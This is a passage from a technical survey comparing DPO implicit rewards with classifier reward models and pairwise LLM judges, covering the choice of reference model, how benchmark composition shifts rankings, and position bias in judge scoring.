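Removing the reference model barely changes the Reasoning score for most models, and the score rises for 11 of the 14. Half of the Reasoning score comes from code, where the correct and buggy versions often differ by only one or two tokens. Because their length and wording are almost the same, the two versions start from similar log-probabilities, and the reference model has less to correct. A model trained on a lot of code is also likely to give the bug a low probability without any preference training. This may be why the reference-free score does well here, although the paper doesn't test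 the explanation.

Without the reference model, the Qwen models gain 25 to 36 points on Chat, while the other 11 models lose between 1.7 and 16.2. Because the maximum score is 100, Qwen1.5 7B Chat can have scored at most 64.2 with the reference model. Lambert and colleagues say that Qwen's developers don't clearly document which reference model they used, so the testers may have picked the wrong one. But the same reference models improve Qwen's scores on Chat Hard and Safety by 27 points or more, which a completely unsuitable reference would be unlikely to do. Mixtral's developers don't clearly document their reference model either, yet Mixtral loses more than any other model when the testers leave it out.

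Liu and colleagues ran a cleaner test on four DPO models, each trained on a different preference dataset, because they knew that the reference model was Tülu 2 13B. With the reference model, the four scored between 57.5% and 62.1% on RM-Bench, above classifiers trained on the same data. Without it, their scores fell by 6.3 to 14.2 points, which put them below those classifiers.

Two of the four fell to 44.6% and 47.8%, below the 50% that guessing would give. A length penalty alone wouldn't explain this. RM-Bench has three versions of every answer (short, long, and long with formatting) and compares each version of the chosen answer with each version of the rejected one. A score that always favoured the shorter answer would be wrong in most comparisons where the chosen answer is longer and right in most where it is shorter, so its accuracy would be about 50%.

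### Wrong and undocumented reference models

Using the wrong reference model may be worse than using none. Lambert and colleagues tried a similar but different base model as the reference and found that accuracy dropped to about random guessing. They give no figures for this test and don't name the models, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, the 14 models in their other comparison averaged between 59.6 and 66.8 with no reference model.

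The worked example suggests how this can happen. DPO training holds the policy close to its reference model, so the changes in log-probability that make up the reward may be fairly small. The log-probabilities that two separately trained base models assign to the same answer can easily differ by more than that. The score then mostly reflects differences between the base models, which have little to do with what people prefer.

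Finding the right reference model can be difficult even when a developer names the base model. Before DPO, developers usually train a base model to imitate example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the resulting model is normally the reference. *RMGAP* calls it the SFT model, but Liu and colleagues say it is typically the "base model" on which the policy's training builds, a phrase that could mean the model before or after SFT.

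For their dialogue experiment, Rafailov and colleagues had no ready-made SFT model. They took Pythia-2.8B, an open base model, trained it on the chosen answers alone and used the result as the reference. A tester who knew only that the policy came from Pythia-2.8B might use the original base model instead. The score would then be

β × log( π / π_base ) = β × log( π / π_SFT ) + β × log( π_SFT / π_base )

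The first term on the right is the reward DPO learned, and the second is what the extra training step changed. The second term might even help here, because that step taught the model to imitate answers people had chosen. With other training data, the second term might mainly reward a particular format or tone. Either way, the benchmark would be testing a different reward from the one DPO fitted to the preference pairs.

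### What a DPO entry measures

A DPO entry's score on a leaderboard depends on two models, the trained policy and the reference model, even if the table lists only the policy. Its accuracy can change because someone trained a better policy or the tester chose a different reference model. Two entries with the same policy but different reference models are different reward models, so a developer who wants to use one for best-of-N has to run the same pair the benchmark tested.

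The entry is also weak evidence of how well the policy writes. People who chat with Qwen1.5 7B Chat never use its reference model, so they get the same answers whether its benchmark score is 71.3 or 66.8. Leaderboard maintainers could avoid much of the confusion by naming both the policy and the reference model, noting whether the developer confirmed the reference, and marking reference-free scores as a separate kind of entry.

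## Classifiers and implicit rewards trained on the same data

Naming the reference model makes clear what a DPO entry measures, but not whether a classifier trained on the same data would be a better reward model. Leaderboard scores can't show this, because the entries also differ in base model, training data and number of passes over the data.

The choice of training data alone can have a large effect on a classifier's score. Lin and colleagues trained classifiers from Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, separately on three preference datasets. The classifiers' RewardBench averages ranged from 56.3 to 69.4.

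A controlled study trains a classifier and a DPO model from the same language model and preference dataset, then tests both on the same pairs. The experimenter still has to choose the training settings. Identical settings may suit one kind of model better, but tuning each kind separately means they no longer get the same training. Lin and colleagues tuned them separately and settled on one pass over the data for classifiers and two for DPO. During tuning, DPO's accuracy with the larger Gemma-7B ranged from 78.1% to 80.5% depending on the settings, a range nearly as large as the average gap they later reported between classifiers and implicit rewards.

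### Level on familiar data, behind on other datasets

Lin and colleagues used three starting models (Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B) and three training datasets. HH-RLHF contains dialogues that people labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness, Arena contains votes by Chatbot Arena users, and UltraFeedback contains GPT-4's judgments on a broad mix of prompts. The researchers tested each reward model on held-out pairs from its own training dataset and on five out-of-distribution datasets, which come from a different source or differ in style. They repeated each run with three random seeds.

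| Starting model | Training data | Own dataset: classifier | Own dataset: implicit | Other datasets: classifier | Other datasets: implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Arena | 75.3 | 74.6 | 62.2 | 59.2 |
| Gemma-2B | HH-RLHF | 70.8 | 70.8 | 64.1 | 59.7 |
| Gemma-2B | UltraFeedback | 77.5 | 74.8 | 65.6 | 62.0 |
| Gemma-7B | Arena | 79.1 | 81.2 | 65.3 | 64.3 |
| Gemma-7B | HH-RLHF | 71.7 | 75.3 | 68.3 | 66.3 |
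| Gemma-7B | UltraFeedback | 82.5 | 79.9 | 69.0 | 67.7 |
| Mistral-7B | Arena | 78.8 | 81.1 | 64.6 | 62.6 |
| Mistral-7B | HH-RLHF | 72.3 | 70.7 | 68.1 | 63.2 |
| Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | 81.6 | 81.7 | 69.2 | 66.4 |

The two kinds of reward model perform about equally on the datasets they were trained on. The classifier won 52% of these comparisons, and the average difference in the table is less than 0.1 points. On other datasets, the classifier is ahead in all nine rows and won over 90% of the comparisons. Lin and colleagues report that across all their experiments, which they count as 35, the implicit reward trailed on unfamiliar data by 3% on average and 7% at most. An implicit reward can trail on other datasets even when it fits its training data well. With Gemma-7B trained on HH-RLHF, it leads by 3.6 points on HH-RLHF but trails by 2.0 elsewhere.

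The figure of over 90% probably counts each run's average over the five unfamiliar datasets. When the Gemma-2B results are broken down by dataset, the classifier wins less often, in 11 of 15 cases. The implicit reward trained on Arena slightly outperforms the classifier on UltraFeedback and Nectar, both labelled by GPT-4, and the one trained on HH-RLHF does so on summaries.

The classifier did better in two further experiments with Gemma-2B, each of which changed one thing. One changed the prompts by training the reward models on summaries of Reddit posts and testing them on summaries of news articles. The other still took its prompts from UltraFeedback, but Llama 3 models wrote new answers and GPT-4 labelled them.

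Held-out data from a reward model's own training dataset can still test how well the model copes with new kinds of answers. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) examined OpenAI's dataset of Reddit summaries. Its training pairs compare summaries from 47 different pairings of models and other sources, while its validation pairs cover 241 pairings. They trained classifiers at three sizes (1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters) with four random seeds each, and attribute the classifiers' lower validation accuracy to the unfamiliar sources.

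The breakdown for Gemma-2B also helps interpret the Prior Sets section of RewardBench, where DPO models on the leaderboard score about 20 points below classifiers. When Lin and colleagues trained both kinds of model on Arena or UltraFeedback, the classifier led by only 1 to 4 points on HH-RLHF and on summaries, which resemble much of the data in Prior Sets. The comparison is rough, because Gemma-2B is small and both kinds did poorly on these tests, but it suggests that most of the 20-point gap comes from differences in training data or base model, and only a small part from using an implicit reward.

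### The order on RewardBench depends on the training data

Lin and colleagues also ran their Gemma-2B models on RewardBench.

| Training data | Kind | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Classifier | 89.6 | 35.9 | 37.7 | 62.0 | 56.3 |
| Arena | Implicit | 95.8 | 37.5 | 33.3 | 73.6 | 60.1 |
| HH-RLHF | Classifier | 89.3 | 40.4 | 74.1 | 70.3 | 68.5 |
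| HH-RLHF | Implicit | 65.6 | 47.7 | 68.2 | 65.0 | 61.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Classifier | 95.8 | 46.6 | 52.4 | 83.0 | 69.4 |
| UltraFeedback | Implicit | 93.8 | 39.1 | 50.5 | 71.7 | 63.8 |

In this comparison, the training data determines whether DPO or the classifier scores higher. DPO leads by 3.8 points when both are trained on Arena data, and the classifier leads by 6.9 points when both are trained on HH-RLHF. The starting model, benchmark and training procedure are the same in both cases.

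Much of the reversal comes from Reasoning, the section on maths and code. The implicit reward leads by 11.6 points there after training on Arena and trails by 11.2 after training on UltraFeedback. Lin and colleagues suspect that RewardBench's two chat sections help the Arena-trained DPO model, but they don't explain the Reasoning result, since they didn't train on reasoning data.

### RM-Bench points the other way

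Liu and colleagues tested four DPO models with and without their reference model. These models belong to Ai2's Tülu 2.5 series, which also has a classifier trained on each of the same preference datasets. Each training set had 60,000 examples. The table compares the classifiers with the DPO models, which are scored here with their reference model.

| Training data | Classifier | Implicit | Lead of the implicit reward |
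|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 60.1 | 62.1 | 2.0 |
| StackExchange | 56.9 | 59.9 | 3.0 |
| Nectar | 54.1 | 58.8 | 4.7 |
| Chatbot Arena | 52.2 | 57.5 | 5.3 |

The implicit reward scores higher in all four comparisons, by an average of 3.8 points. This is about as large as the classifier's average lead on unfamiliar data in the study by Lin and colleagues, but it comes from far fewer models. The comparisons cover only one model size, with one result per model and no repeated runs. If the two kinds of reward model were equally good and the four results independent, the implicit reward would still win all four about one time in 16.

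Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference model gives DPO its advantage, because accuracy drops sharply without it. But the drop doesn't explain why DPO beats a classifier, because it comes from comparing the correct DPO formula with one that omits the reference model.

### An explanation that fails

Razin and colleagues look for the cause of the gap, starting with an intuitive explanation from earlier researchers. A classifier only has to recognise a good answer. DPO raises the reward of a good answer by making the model more likely to write it, so an implicit reward seems to require the ability to write good answers. If so, it should do worse than a classifier wherever writing an answer is harder than checking one.

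Razin and colleagues prove that the harder skill isn't necessary. Suppose an implicit reward has to score every correct answer to a prompt at least δ higher than every incorrect one. They construct a model that does this and whose total probability of writing a correct answer satisfies

π(correct | x) ≤ π_ref(correct | x) × exp(δ/β)

The construction multiplies the reference model's probability for every correct answer by exp(δ/β), leaves the probabilities of incorrect answers unchanged, and then rescales them all to sum to 1. The rescaling multiplies the probability of every answer to a prompt by the same factor, so the rewards of correct and incorrect answers differ by exactly δ.

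With δ and β both at 0.1, the factor is about 2.7. If the reference model writes a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the new model can rank every pair correctly while writing one at most 2.7 times in a billion, which makes it useless for generating answers.

The proof shows that such a model exists, but training might not find it. Razin and colleagues therefore ran an experiment on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but computer scientists believe that finding one is hard in general. Each prompt described a network of 10 points. The chosen answer was a valid route, and the rejected answer listed the same points in an order that didn't work. Both kinds of reward model started from Pythia-1B and learned from 1,000 such pairs.

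On 200 new networks, the implicit reward ranked 99.3% of the pairs correctly and the classifier 98.0%. When asked to write a route for each network, the DPO models produced no valid ones, even for the networks in their training data. The test allowed only one attempt per network, so it doesn't show that they could never succeed, but their success rate was clearly far below their ranking accuracy.

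According to Razin and colleagues, Swamy and colleagues (2025) argued that DPO usually gives worse results than RLHF because checking an answer is often easier than writing one. Razin and colleagues accept that this may help explain why the policies differ in quality, but they deny that it explains why implicit rewards rank answers less accurately.

### What one training step does to other answers

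They base their own explanation on how training on one preference pair changes the reward of an answer that isn't in the training data. To simplify the mathematics, they assume that training changes only the model's last layer. The earlier layers turn a text into a hidden representation, a long list of numbers that reflects much of its meaning, so these representations stay fixed.

Let the training pair be a prompt x with a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, and let h(x, y) be the hidden representation of a prompt and answer. For a classifier, one step changes the reward of a new answer y′ to a prompt x′ by

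η × g × ⟨ h(x′, y′), h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻) ⟩

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and g = σ(r(x, y⁻) − r(x, y⁺)) is a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when the classifier ranks the training pair wrongly. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which multiplies matching entries of two vectors and adds the results. It is positive when the vectors point in a similar direction.

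Training the classifier on a preference pair raises its reward for a new answer if that answer's representation is closer in direction to the chosen answer's than to the rejected one's. The words matter only through their effect on the representation. If "yes" and "sure" have similar representations, training the classifier to reward "yes" also teaches it to reward "sure".

For an implicit reward, the change is approximately

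η × g × β² × [ Σ_k Σ_l ρ_kl(y⁺) × ⟨ h(x′, y′_<k), h(x, y⁺_<l) ⟩ − Σ_k Σ_l ρ_kl(y⁻) × ⟨ h(x′, y′_<k), h(x, y⁻_<l) ⟩ ]

The sums compare every token k of the new answer with every token l of the training answer, and "<k" means the text before token k. Similar representations still matter, but the coefficient ρ multiplies each comparison. For a training answer v it equals

ρ_kl(v) = 1[y′_k = v_l] − π(y′_k | x, v_<l) − π(v_l | x′, y′_<k) + Σ_t π(t | x′, y′_<k) × π(t | x, v_<l)

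The first term is 1 if the two tokens are identical and 0 otherwise. The next two are the probabilities of the new token in the old token's place and of the old token in the new token's place. The last term sums over all tokens t and measures how similar the model's predictions are in the two places.

This can go wrong. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 50%, "sure" 40% and "no" 10% in both places. The last term is then 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.42. If the chosen and new answers both have "yes", ρ is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.42 = 0.42. If the new answer has "sure" instead, ρ is 0 − 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.42 = −0.48. So when the representations in the two places are similar, rewarding "yes" lowers the reward of "sure", even though both words express agreement.

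The probabilities of all possible words at a given position must add up to 1, so raising the probability of one word lowers that of others, and the most likely alternatives can lose the most. Words that could replace each other are often likely at the same position, so an implicit reward can penalise a good answer for using a synonym for a preferred word. Lowering the probability of a rejected word can also raise the reward of a bad answer that uses a synonym for it.

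### A case where the implicit reward learns nothing transferable

Razin and colleagues turn this into a theorem about a deliberately simple case. It assumes that

- the hidden representations stay fixed during training
- every answer in the training data is a single token
- both kinds of reward model are able to rank the whole training set correctly
- training uses ordinary gradient descent with a small enough learning rate, and the implicit reward's reference model is its own starting point.

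The test pairs also consist of single-token answers, none of which appeared in training. In this setting, both kinds of reward model learn to rank all the training pairs correctly. On the test pairs, the implicit reward is exactly 50% accurate throughout training.

The proof for the implicit reward starts from the last layer, which stores one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. For two single-token answers to the same prompt, the difference between their log-probabilities depends only on their own two rows. Training on a pair therefore changes only the rows of the chosen and rejected tokens. Two tokens that never appeared in training keep their original rows, so the difference between their log-probabilities stays the same as in the reference model. The implicit reward subtracts the reference model's log-probabilities, so the two tokens get equal rewards.

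The model scores 50% because Razin and colleagues give half a point for a tie. It would score 0% under RewardBench's rule, which counts a tie as a miss.

The classifier does better if the representations are helpful. In the theorem, u* is the shortest weight vector that scores every chosen answer in the training data at least 1 higher than its rejected partner. After enough training, the classifier correctly ranks every test pair that u* ranks correctly. But u* could itself fail on new answers if the representations don't capture the relevant difference.

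Real answers contain hundreds of tokens, most of which occur somewhere in the training data, so the theorem describes an extreme case. It also depends on which words the training answers used. Razin and colleagues cite a result by Im and Li (2025) showing that, under similar conditions, an implicit reward can generalise well to new prompts if the answers stay the same.

### Agreeing in other words

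Razin and colleagues tested the argument with all layers being trained, using prompts that ask whether a model agrees with a statement. They wrote four chosen answers that agreed, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and four rejected answers that disagreed, such as "My judgement: no". After training, they tested the reward models on the original answers and on new wordings, including "My response would be absolutely" and "I lean toward nope".

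With the original wordings, the classifiers and the implicit rewards both got every pair right. With the new wordings, the classifiers still got every pair right, but the implicit rewards got about 2% of them right. These figures are averages over four language models and three random seeds. Other learning rates and values of β gave similar results.

Guessing would have scored 50%, so an accuracy of 2% means that the implicit rewards almost always ranked the wrong answer higher. The negative values of ρ explain how this can happen. Training raised the probability of the few agreeing words in the data but lowered that of other agreeing words. It also lowered the probability of the disagreeing words in the data, while raising that of other disagreeing words. The experiment was designed to produce this effect, with 80 training prompts, eight possible answers and 50 passes over the data. Ordinary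 preference data has far more varied wording, which should weaken the effect.

### Rewording and new domains

In the last set of experiments, Razin and colleagues trained six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary preference data. They used either 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback or 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a dataset of right and wrong maths solutions. Unlike Lin and colleagues, they gave both kinds of reward model the same learning rate and five passes over the data, and checked that both fitted the training pairs about equally well.

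They also trained their pointwise judge, which uses the probability of "Yes" as its reward. Their analysis suggests that this judge should behave like a classifier, because its score also depends on the representation of the whole answer.

The tests used 200 pairs from each of several sources, including three altered versions of UltraFeedback. GPT-4.1 had paraphrased the answers in one version, translated them into French in another, and translated them into Spanish in the third. In a manual check, 39 of 40 paraphrases kept the original meaning. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the six models and three seeds.

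| Test data | Trained on UltraFeedback: classifier | Implicit | Judge | Trained on RewardMATH: classifier | Implicit | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 | 71.4 | 48.7 | 47.5 | 54.0 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 | 66.7 | 46.7 | 43.3 | 53.0 |
| UltraFeedback, French | 64.5 | 61.6 | 66.0 | 48.4 | 47.5 | 55.2 |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 | 67.2 | 48.5 | 46.2 | 54.8 |
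| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 | 56.5 | 97.1 | 97.2 | 97.9 |
| RewardBench maths | 51.3 | 73.7 | 49.7 | 98.8 | 51.5 | 91.8 |
| RewardBench code | 75.4 | 83.0 | 78.6 | 60.4 | 74.0 | 64.5 |

Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit rewards do worse than classifiers when the wording changes, and equally well or better when the domain changes. For models trained on UltraFeedback, the altered versions are new wordings of familiar material, and maths and code are new domains. For models trained on RewardMATH, RewardBench's maths items are the new wording, and chat and code are the new domains.

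The contrast is clearest on RewardBench's maths items. The implicit reward beats the classifier by 22 points after training on UltraFeedback, but after training on RewardMATH it scores about the same as guessing and trails the classifier by 47 points. The judge shows the same pattern as the classifier across the two datasets.

The results for paraphrases and translations support the conclusion less directly. Among the models trained on UltraFeedback, the classifier leads the implicit reward by 10.6 points on the original answers and by 10.8 on the paraphrases, so rewording hardly changes the gap. Translation shrinks the gap to 2.9 points in French and 5.0 in Spanish. Razin and colleagues attribute the original gap to the same cause, arguing that new answers from the same dataset also express familiar kinds of content in new words. This is plausible, but the paraphrases don't test it separately.

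The evidence on new domains is also uneven. The classifiers and implicit rewards trained on maths all score below 50% on the four UltraFeedback tests, so their ranking there means little. The implicit reward's advantage comes from code, where it scores higher after both kinds of training, and from RewardBench's maths items after training on UltraFeedback. But the same implicit reward only ties with the classifier on RewardMATH, which also tests maths. If it were better at recognising correct maths, it should have won there too, so it may instead have picked up some feature of how RewardBench's solutions are written.

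The theory doesn't explain these wins either. It gives a reason to expect classifiers to do better on reworded answers, but not in a new domain. The implicit reward's 22-point lead needs a further cause, and Razin and colleagues say that other factors probably contribute. They tested two, by training classifiers on the representations of all tokens and training implicit rewards without a reference model, but neither change altered the overall pattern.

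### How far the explanation reconciles the studies

None of the three papers tests whether this account explains why Lin and colleagues' findings conflict with Liu and colleagues', so the following is inference from their published figures.

The account broadly fits the results. The classifier did better in Lin and colleagues' tests, which mostly used other datasets of general questions and answers, where much of the content is familiar but the wording is new. In RM-Bench, maths and code make up half of the average score. That half is at least partly a new domain for a reward model trained on Nectar or Chatbot Arena, and the implicit reward had its largest leads with those two datasets. Its lead was smaller with StackExchange, which probably contains a lot of code and maths.

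The details fit the account by Razin and colleagues less well. Lin and colleagues observed that the implicit reward of Gemma-2B suffered most when both prompts and answers differed heavily from the training data, and that it could outperform the classifier when they were similar to that data, as with Arena and Nectar. One would expect nearly the reverse from Razin and colleagues' account.

The two studies also reached opposite results on RewardBench's maths and code tasks, although both trained on UltraFeedback. Lin and colleagues found the classifier ahead by 11 points on the Reasoning section, which gives maths and code equal weight. Applying the same weighting to Razin and colleagues' results puts the implicit reward ahead by 15 points.

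Most of this disagreement comes from the classifiers. The implicit rewards score 72% and 78% in the two studies, while the classifiers score 83% and 63%. Lin and colleagues trained on about 100,000 examples, about 50 times as many as Razin and colleagues. UltraFeedback draws on several broad collections of prompts, so a sample that large probably includes enough maths and code that these are no longer new domains. If this is right, the account still holds, but whether a domain counts as new depends on the size of the training set as well as its source. The studies also used different language models and training settings, and either difference could contribute.

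RM-Bench's results by domain also cast doubt on the explanation that new domains account for the implicit reward's lead. Tülu 2 DPO 13B gets 66.4% on chat, 85.4% on safety, 51.4% on maths and 51.8% on code. A 70B classifier from the Tülu 2.5 series gets 59.7%, 81.3%, 56.9% and 53.4%. The implicit reward leads on chat and safety and trails on maths and code, the opposite of what that explanation suggests. This is weak evidence because the two models differ in size and perhaps in data. A better test would be to break down by domain the scores of the eight models that Liu and colleagues compared. If the implicit reward's lead came mainly from chat and safety, new domains couldn't explain it.

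A different explanation for RM-Bench is that its right and wrong answers are often nearly identical. In one example, the correct answer says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one says entanglement. A classifier scored them 4.48 and 4.47. An implicit reward adds up a contribution from every token, so one wrong word directly changes the score, whereas a classifier has to preserve the difference in a single representation of the whole answer. RewardBench's code items also tend to differ by only a token or two, and the implicit reward scored higher on them after both kinds of training in the experiments by Razin and colleagues. None of these studies isolated this effect, but an experimenter could by varying how many words the two answers share.

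### The mix of items can decide the winner

Whatever the cause, the figures from Razin and colleagues show how much a benchmark's composition matters. An example would be testing their UltraFeedback-trained models on a benchmark made up only of paraphrased UltraFeedback answers and RewardBench maths items.

| Share of paraphrased chat | Share of maths | Classifier | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
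| 80% | 20% | 65.2 | 61.1 |
| 67% | 33% | 63.0 | 63.1 |
| 50% | 50% | 60.0 | 65.8 |

The classifier scores 4 points higher than the implicit reward model on the first version and 6 points lower on the last, although the reward models and the individual items haven't changed. The two kinds of model score the same when about two thirds of the items are paraphrased chat.

Benchmark makers can't solve this by finding the right proportions, because whether an item is a rewording or a new domain depends on each reward model's training data. The maths items in this example are a new domain for models trained on UltraFeedback, but they are rewordings for models trained on RewardMATH, and adding more of them would help the classifier in that case. Leaderboard models are trained on many different datasets, some undisclosed, so the same proportions can favour the classifier in one comparison and the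 implicit reward in another.

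## How answer order changes a judge's score

A benchmark's ranking can depend on the order of the answers as well as on its mix of items. A judge that reads two answers in one prompt may change its verdict when they are swapped. Zheng and colleagues use the term "position bias" for a judge's tendency to favour one position in the prompt. In their 2023 tests, all the judges showed strong position bias, and most favoured the first answer.

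### Why order can sway a pairwise judge

Order can't affect classifiers or implicit rewards, because they score each answer separately. Comparing the two scores in the opposite order only turns the estimated probability around:

σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 − σ(r_B − r_A)

The same answer wins either way.

Let f(x, A, B) be the probability that a pairwise judge picks the first answer when given prompt x and answers A and B in that order. Without order effects, f(x, A, B) would equal 1 − f(x, B, A), but a language model's design doesn't guarantee this. The model processes text from left to right, so the first answer can affect how it processes the second, but not the reverse. Zheng and colleagues suspect that position bias comes from left-to-right processing or from the training data, but left the question for later work.

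A simple model helps explain when a verdict flips. Log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of one verdict divided by the probability of the other, so 0 means 50%. Let d be the log-odds in favour of A without any order effect, and let b be a constant bonus for whichever answer comes first. The log-odds for A are d + b when A comes first and d − b when it comes second. If d is 0.5 and b is 1, the judge has an 82% chance of picking A when it comes first and a 38% chance when it comes second. The likelier verdict changes whenever b is larger than d, so flips should be most common on close pairs. This fits earlier work by Shi and colleagues (2025), which *DIAL* (2026) cites for the finding that order sensitivity varies with the judge, the task and the difficulty of the comparison.

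Judging one answer at a time avoids order effects, as *Split and Merge* (2023) notes, but it gives up direct comparison. Suppose two solutions to a maths problem differ in only one line, where one of them contains an error. A pairwise judge can find that line and check it, while a pointwise judge has to notice the error without the comparison and may rate both solutions 8 out of 10. In *Writing-Zero* (2025), Jia, Yang and colleagues chose pairwise judging for creative writing because they consider comparisons more robust than absolute scores where quality is subjective.

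*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that the order in which a prompt lists the possible ratings also biases the rating a pointwise judge gives. This bias doesn't favour one answer for coming before the other.

### One judge with accuracies from 60% to 90%

Suppose a pairwise judge reads 100 preference pairs in both orders. On 60 pairs it picks the chosen answer both times, on 10 it picks the rejected answer both times, and on the other 30 it picks whichever answer comes first. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) calls such a reversal a position flip and notes that exactly one of the two verdicts is right. The judge's accuracy depends on the benchmark's rule for scoring these 30 pairs, while a classifier that gets 72 pairs right scores 72% under any rule.

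| Rule | Judge | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer always first | 90% | 72% |
| Chosen answer always second | 60% | 72% |
| One random order per pair | 75% on average | 72% |
| Both orders, half a point for a flip | 75% | 72% |
| Both orders, both verdicts must be right | 60% | 72% |

The judge ranks above the classifier under three of these rules and below it under two. Random order and half credit give the same result on average, but random order adds chance variation. With 30 flipping pairs, this variation has a standard deviation of 2.7 points, nearly as large as the judge's 3-point lead. Half credit removes it but needs twice as many runs.

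The most informative scoring rule depends on how a developer will use the judge. Running it once per pair, with the answers in random order, gives about 75 correct verdicts. Running it in both orders and discarding contradictions leaves 70 verdicts, of which 60 (86%) are correct. Requiring both verdicts to be right counts the 30 contradictions as errors, although a coin toss would get about 15 of them right and put the judge ahead of the classifier.

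Half credit has the opposite weakness of hiding how often a judge changes its verdict when the answers are swapped. A second judge that got 75 pairs right in both orders and 25 wrong in both would also score 75%, but it would never change its verdict after a swap, whereas the first judge does so on almost a third of the pairs.

### Guessing scores 25% or 50%

Requiring both verdicts to be right also lowers the score a pairwise judge would get by guessing. If it guesses independently each time, it gets both orders right 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5). A classifier that gives each answer one random score ranks the two answers the same way in both orders, so it still gets 50%.

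Scores can be adjusted for this by measuring how much of the distance between guessing and a perfect score each model covers, but no single adjustment works for all judges because nobody knows in advance how a judge guesses. With a guessing score of 25%, the judge in the example covers (60 − 25) / (100 − 25), or 47%, and the classifier covers (72 − 50) / (100 − 50), or 44%, which reverses their order again. The 25% assumes that the judge guesses independently each time it sees a pair. A judge that picks the first answer whenever it is unsure gets none of those pairs right in both orders, so its guessing score is 0%. A judge that picks the longer answer when unsure would score 50% if length had nothing to do with correctness.

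Answer order affects a published comparison, *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024). *JudgeBench* built 350 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer to hard questions, and ran each judge on every pair in both orders. A judge gets a pair right if it picks the correct answer in both orders, or in one order with a tie in the other. Contradictory verdicts and ties in both orders count as wrong. A judge that chose at random between a win, a tie and a loss in each order would score 33%.

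Tan and colleagues nevertheless compare judges with a random baseline of 50%, which is correct for the classifiers they also tested. They describe GPT-4o with a simple prompt, which scored 50.9%, as no better than guessing. Leaving ties aside, a judge that is right in both orders on 50.9% of pairs has an average accuracy over the two orders of between 50.9%, if its verdict never flips, and 75.4%, if it flips on all the other pairs. The published figure alone isn't enough to determine where GPT-4o falls in this range.

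### The rules that benchmarks use

Ai2's RewardBench script counts one verdict per pair, and either answer may come first. In RewardBench 2, order can matter only when a judge sees all four answers together. Malik and colleagues don't specify the order of the answers in that prompt. In their description, the judge chooses once per item and doesn't see the answers again in a different order.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can predict which answer a particular user would prefer. It shows judges the two answers in random order, has classifiers score each answer separately, and reports both kinds of model in one table. Guessing gives 50% for both, so this comparison is fairer than one under JudgeBench's rule. But the random order adds some luck to the judges' scores. If reversing the order changed a judge's choice on 30% of the 767 pairs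 in the smallest of the three domains, the shuffling alone would add a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point to its score there.

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) runs judges on the same answers in both orders and reports how often the two verdicts contradict each other. Reporting this rate alongside accuracy lets readers see how much of a judge's score depends on order.

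### How often recent judges flip

Qin, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *ReflectRM* both ordinary accuracy and accuracy when the judge must choose correctly in both answer orders. They tested Qwen3-4B, a small general model, and ReflectRM, a judge they trained from it. Their benchmarks include RMB, which covers 49 kinds of real-world task, and PPE-Preference, which has 16,000 pairs labelled by people.

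If ordinary accuracy gives about half credit for flips, as it would with random order, then the share of pairs that flip is

flips = 2 × (ordinary accuracy − accuracy with both orders right)

The table applies this to their results. The flip shares are estimates, partly because the test of both orders used a random sample of 1,000 pairs from each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B: ordinary | Both orders right | Estimated flips | ReflectRM: ordinary | Both orders right | Estimated flips |
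|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 84.8 | 74.8 | 20% | 86.7 | 81.1 | 11% |
| RM-Bench | 75.4 | 60.5 | 30% | 77.7 | 66.6 | 22% |
| RMB | 70.4 | 52.3 | 36% | 77.1 | 68.3 | 18% |
| PPE-Preference | 60.1 | 34.9 | 50% | 64.2 | 51.7 | 25% |

For Qwen3-4B, the estimated share of flips rises as accuracy falls, as expected if close pairs flip most. Answer order appears to decide about half of its verdicts on PPE-Preference, which can't be seen from its ordinary accuracy of 60.1%. A classifier with the same ordinary accuracy would still score 60.1% under the stricter rule.

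A larger comparison, *Reliability without Validity* (2026), covers 21 judges on answer pairs from MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' question set. Each judge compared every pair in both orders, and the paper measured how far the share of verdicts for one position was from 50%. This ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, which picked one position about 69% of the time.

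This measure gives a judge's overall lean toward one position, which can be much smaller than the share of pairs on which it flips. If every run produces a winner, the lean is half the difference between the share of pairs on which the judge picks the first answer twice and the share on which it picks the second answer twice. On that assumption, Qwen 3 8B must have flipped on at least 38% of pairs. A judge that picked the first answer twice on 20% of pairs and the second answer twice on another 20% would have no lean but would still flip on 40%. Gemini could therefore have flipped on many pairs, even though its result rules out a strong overall preference for one position.

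The direction of the bias also varies. *BayesJudge* (2026) examined three judges on SummEval, a dataset of summaries. It classed 908 of Claude Haiku 4.5's comparisons as biased. The judge picked the second answer both times in 794 of these and the first answer both times in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 biased comparisons, with 68 for the second answer and 38 for the first. A benchmark that always put the chosen answer second would therefore raise Claude Haiku 4.5's score and lower the scores of the 2023 judges that favoured the first answer.

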